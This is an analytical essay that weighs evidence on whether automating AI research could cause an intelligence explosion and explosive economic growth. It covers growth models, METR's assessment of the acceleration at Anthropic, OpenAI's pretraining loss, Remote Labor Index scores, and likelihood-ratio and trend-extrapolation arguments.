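Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* how this loop might work through software alone, without new chips. They estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 on a task that takes a researcher one working day. If AI matched expert researchers and cost no more to run than current models, OpenAI could have the equivalent of about 20 million of them, give or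 take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that the leading AI companies employ.

Even a workforce that large might not make progress accelerate, because improvements get harder to find. The paper uses a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *E*^λ / *A*^β

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software, *E* is research effort and *c* is a constant. λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate then depends on *A*^(λ−β), which rises over time only if λ is larger than β.

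The ratio λ/β, written *r*, is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles for each doubling of research effort when the pace of progress stays constant. The loop therefore accelerates only if *r* is greater than 1.

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who found central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Averaging λ and β across the three areas gives an *r* of about 1.39. The table shows the equation's results with β at about 1 and efficiency initially doubling every 4.5 months, roughly the recent rate.

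| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for nine doublings (about 500-fold) | Pace at the end, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 6.3 years | 0.3 times |
| 1 | The same | 3.4 years | The same |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 2.1 years | 3.5 times |
| 1.39 | 24% shorter | 1.4 years | 11 times |

Two of the three 90% ranges for *r* extend below 1, so the data are compatible with a loop that fades. The estimates may also be too high, because they come from years when computing power was growing fast, and some of the gains attributed to research may have needed the extra computing power. But progress could still be fast with *r* below 1. At 0.8, software would become 500 times as efficient in a little over six years.

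The equation also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. The limited evidence suggests that software improvements can't sustain the loop by themselves if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, but they might if small experiments are informative enough. Chan and colleagues say that settling this will require more data.

Training time is another obstacle. A large training run can take three months or more, but when *r* is 1.39, the last of the nine doublings takes only about two weeks. Developers would have to get most of the later gains by improving models they had already trained, and it is unclear how much those models can be improved.

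*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) connects this loop to the wider economy. In its model, progress in one field of research helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation that assumes full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. Because the simulation assumes full automation of software research, evidence that this is happening has to come from the companies themselves.

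### A doubled pace at Anthropic

The most direct evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave a small METR team access to internal data for about eleven weeks. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team examined computing power, staffing figures, employee surveys and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

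METR's main public measure was an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the speed-up. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

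The doubling is uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. The estimate also depends on the shape of the trend line. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a single jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace, fits the data quite well. That would still be an acceleration, but less than a doubling.

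Outsiders can't check the estimate of AI's share, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

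METR's judgement seems to have surprised its own staff, which is one reason to give it some weight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes partly from bigger training runs and partly from better software. If each contributes half, and training runs keep growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the supply of experiments doesn't change, tripling the pace of software progress takes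 3², or nine, times as much labour. Allowing for the growing difficulty of finding ideas, Cotra suggests that AI now speeds up researchers by perhaps ten times, close to the twelve times that Anthropic employees informally report.

That figure is very sensitive to its inputs. If the pace rose by 1.4 times and AI caused 80% of the increase, the same method gives a labour speed-up of about 2.7. METR's Thomas Kwa makes a separate calculation, summarised in the organisation's *Notes*, from Anthropic's report that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. He argues that this implies individual researchers' speed-up is above two, which is compatible with either figure.

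### Whether AI caused the acceleration

The pace of AI progress has doubled before without much help from AI. On *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the best models started improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Large-scale reinforcement learning (practice on problems, with rewards for success) teaches these models to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, by a similar amount, and Anthropic may have got the same benefit later.

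Epoch AI also finds an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models on three of its four measures. The fourth, based on a test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, shows none.

This explanation fits METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025. The two competing explanations for why the faster pace has lasted lead to different predictions. If Anthropic is getting a one-off benefit from a new training method, its progress should stay at the new rate or slow down. If its models are doing more of the research each year, progress should keep speeding up. Another year of data could favour one explanation, but only if METR or someone else gets access again.

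In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) responds to the finding by predicting that AI will do all AI research much sooner than he previously expected, but he is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. The doubling refutes the strongest claims that computing power limits progress, because extra labour apparently had a large effect without proportionally more experiments. A shortage of computing power could still become serious later, and some software advances may work only on ever larger machines.

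Suppose a break means that world growth leaves its historical range within twenty years. If a break is coming, the chance of seeing a finding like METR's by now might be 60%, since the loop could also start later. If AI is an ordinary general-purpose technology, the chance might be 20%, because a new training method could produce a similar acceleration and METR could be wrong about the cause. The likelihood ratio is then three, so the finding should triple someone's odds of a break. These percentages are rough guesses, but a ratio of 50 would be hard to defend, because the finding would have to be nearly impossible if AI is an ordinary general-purpose technology.

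### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Before developers train a language model to follow instructions, they train it to predict text. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the words that actually come next.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. With loss measured in natural logarithms, the faster rate means the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token rises by about 17% a year, compared with 2% before. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a training run, would suggest a slowdown.

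The new trend covers only about nine months and may reflect delayed work. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used computing power it had built up in the meantime. On the two fitted lines, loss fell by about 0.07 in the roughly three years before the break and by 0.12 in the nine months after it. Averaged over the whole period, that is a little under 0.05 a year, about twice the old rate rather than seven times. A backlog can produce a steep fall only until the company catches up, so gw's explanation will look much weaker if loss is still falling this fast at the end of 2027.

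Loss also does not measure everything that makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. General capability indexes show no break matching the one in the OpenAI data. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use a long run of output, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, a model could get much better at predicting single words without improving as much on long tasks.

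A sudden improvement at one company after a delay is fairly common in ordinary technologies. If the chance of seeing one is 30% when AI will break the pattern of past technologies and 20% when it won't, the likelihood ratio is 1.5.

### Paid projects and mathematical proofs

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is closer to economic output because it tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

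This result bears on a number that the growth models left open, the share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year. Jones and Tonetti estimated that this share has been about 1.7% in private business and 4.2% in computer manufacturing. On the Remote Labor Index, the share of projects that agents could not do well enough fell from 97.5% to 58.7% in thirteen months, which means agents became able to do about 40% of the remaining projects.

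However, Jones and Tonetti tried to estimate what machines actually do, whereas the index measures what agents can do. Its projects can all be done on a computer, and its makers chose them when agents failed at nearly all of them, which left plenty of room for improvement. A client who can't predict which projects an agent will get wrong also has to check them all. Checking matters in programming too, where METR found that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes by recent agents that had passed an automated test.

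An ordinary technology could quite possibly improve rapidly on one set of digital tasks, but earlier technologies did not learn to complete such varied professional projects from start to finish. If this result had a 50% chance of occurring when a break is coming and a 20% chance when one is not, the likelihood ratio would be 2.5.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation. In December Anthropic posted a counterexample, found by one of its models, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about linear operators on infinite-dimensional spaces.

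These proofs refute the claim that AI can only rearrange what people already know. They are weaker evidence about growth, because mathematics suits AI unusually well. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, so a model can make many attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. Chan and colleagues note that some AI research gives similarly fast feedback, while biology may depend more on slow and expensive experiments. An ordinary general-purpose technology that was also a method of invention might well have produced these proofs. If the chance of seeing them were 60% with a break from the past pattern coming and 40% without one, the likelihood ratio would again be 1.5.

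| Evidence | Chance if a break is coming | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's finding at Anthropic | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Remote Labor Index | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
| Mathematical proofs | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |

*Illustrative judgements, not measurements*

The ratios multiply to about 17, which is too high because the findings overlap. Anthropic makes the model with the best score on the Remote Labor Index, and OpenAI's improved pretraining may have helped its models with mathematics. If the other three findings added nothing to the evidence from the acceleration at Anthropic, the combined ratio would be three. A ratio between three and 17, probably in the lower half of that range, is easier to defend.

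### Capability is not diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all these results and still expect economic effects to take decades, because their forecast doesn't depend on how fast AI methods improve. In their view, a score of 41% on freelance projects is evidence about invention, and the delay comes in the stages after invention.

The usual answer is that a feedback loop inside a few laboratories needs hardly any diffusion. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, open their slides with a passage arguing that medicine and law may adopt AI slowly, but that automated AI researchers would be enough to start the loop and could then solve the remaining problems. AI companies have adopted AI quickly. According to figures from Anthropic that Chan and colleagues cite, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved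 code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

This answer holds for the loop but not for economic output. Better AI software adds little to growth until people use it to do other work. Under Jones and Tonetti's formula, even infinitely good software would make the United States only about 2% richer if it took on no new tasks. A much more capable AI would still need robots, permits and customers. Sceptics therefore have a stronger case about AI's effects outside the laboratory than about whether the loop can start.

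Clancy and Besiroglu's estimates show how much this matters, because both already assume AI that can do most or all human tasks. If evidence from the laboratories made both of them certain that such AI would arrive soon, but didn't change their views of what would follow, Besiroglu would still put the chance of growth of about 20% a year per person at 65%, and Clancy would put it at no more than about 20%. The evidence might change Clancy's view somewhat, because he accepts that very fast automation could cause explosive growth, and a strong loop would speed up automation. But to overturn the default for someone like Clancy, the evidence would have to include AI getting past obstacles outside the AI companies, such as a licensing rule or a shortage of equipment.

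### Who has to justify extending an exponential trend

Many measures of AI have grown exponentially, and people disagree about who bears the burden of proof when forecasting from them. Some expect a steady trend to continue by default, so they think anyone who predicts its end must explain what will stop it. Others reply that no exponential trend can last forever, so anyone who extends it must explain why it will last long enough to matter.

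Neither rule favours either side, because growth of 2% a year is exponential too. Sceptics expect that growth to continue and the AI trends to end, while those who predict a break expect the opposite.

Laplace's rule offers a neutral starting point. If we know only that a trend has lasted *n* months, then

chance that it lasts *m* more months = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

| Trend | Months so far | Chance of two more years | Chance of ten more years |
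|---|---|---|---|
| US growth near 2% per person | About 1,800 | 99% | 94% |
| Faster growth in the length of tasks AI can do | About 35 | 60% | 23% |
| Faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss | About 9 | 29% | 8% |

The task lengths come from METR, which measures them by how long the tasks take human experts. Judged by age alone, the 2% growth trend deserves far more confidence than either AI trend, but there is usually other evidence to consider. The earlier history of growth suggested that the 2% trend may depend on people being essential to production. The AI trends depend partly on spending that can't keep rising at its present rate. On Wachter and Wachter's figures, capital spending by five large technology companies will rise from 2.4% of US output in 2026 to 3.4% in 2027. Four more years of growth at that rate would bring it to about 14%, a huge share for five companies. A sceptic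 who points to this limit gives a reason for the AI trends to slow, unlike one who says only that "exponentials always end". The reply is that better software could partly replace the extra spending. Whether it can depends on *r* and on how much computing power experiments need.

Forecasters also have to decide whether a recent change in a trend is real. METR first estimated that the length of tasks AI could complete doubled every seven months. It noted that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, but it had only six data points for this. According to *METR Time Horizons*, later data confirmed the change, with a doubling time of about three and a half months. Over two years, that means a 116-fold increase instead of an 11-fold one, so ignoring the early hint would have led to a large underestimate. This is only one case, though, and people are more likely to remember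 the hints that turned out to be right.

A total can also accelerate when none of its parts does. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. Projecting the acceleration forward would be wrong even if both companies kept growing at their old rates, because the total can never grow faster than Anthropic.

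The burden of proof depends on how far someone extends the trend. Chan and colleagues calculate that if task lengths keep doubling at the recent rate, AI will be able to do research projects that take a human expert several months by mid-2028. The trend has lasted about three years and would need to continue for less than two more, so someone who rejects this forecast should name an obstacle likely to appear before then. The trend alone is far from enough to support a forecast of explosive growth in 2040, which also needs reasons to think that AI's abilities will carry over to physical work and that firms and governments will let it do that work.
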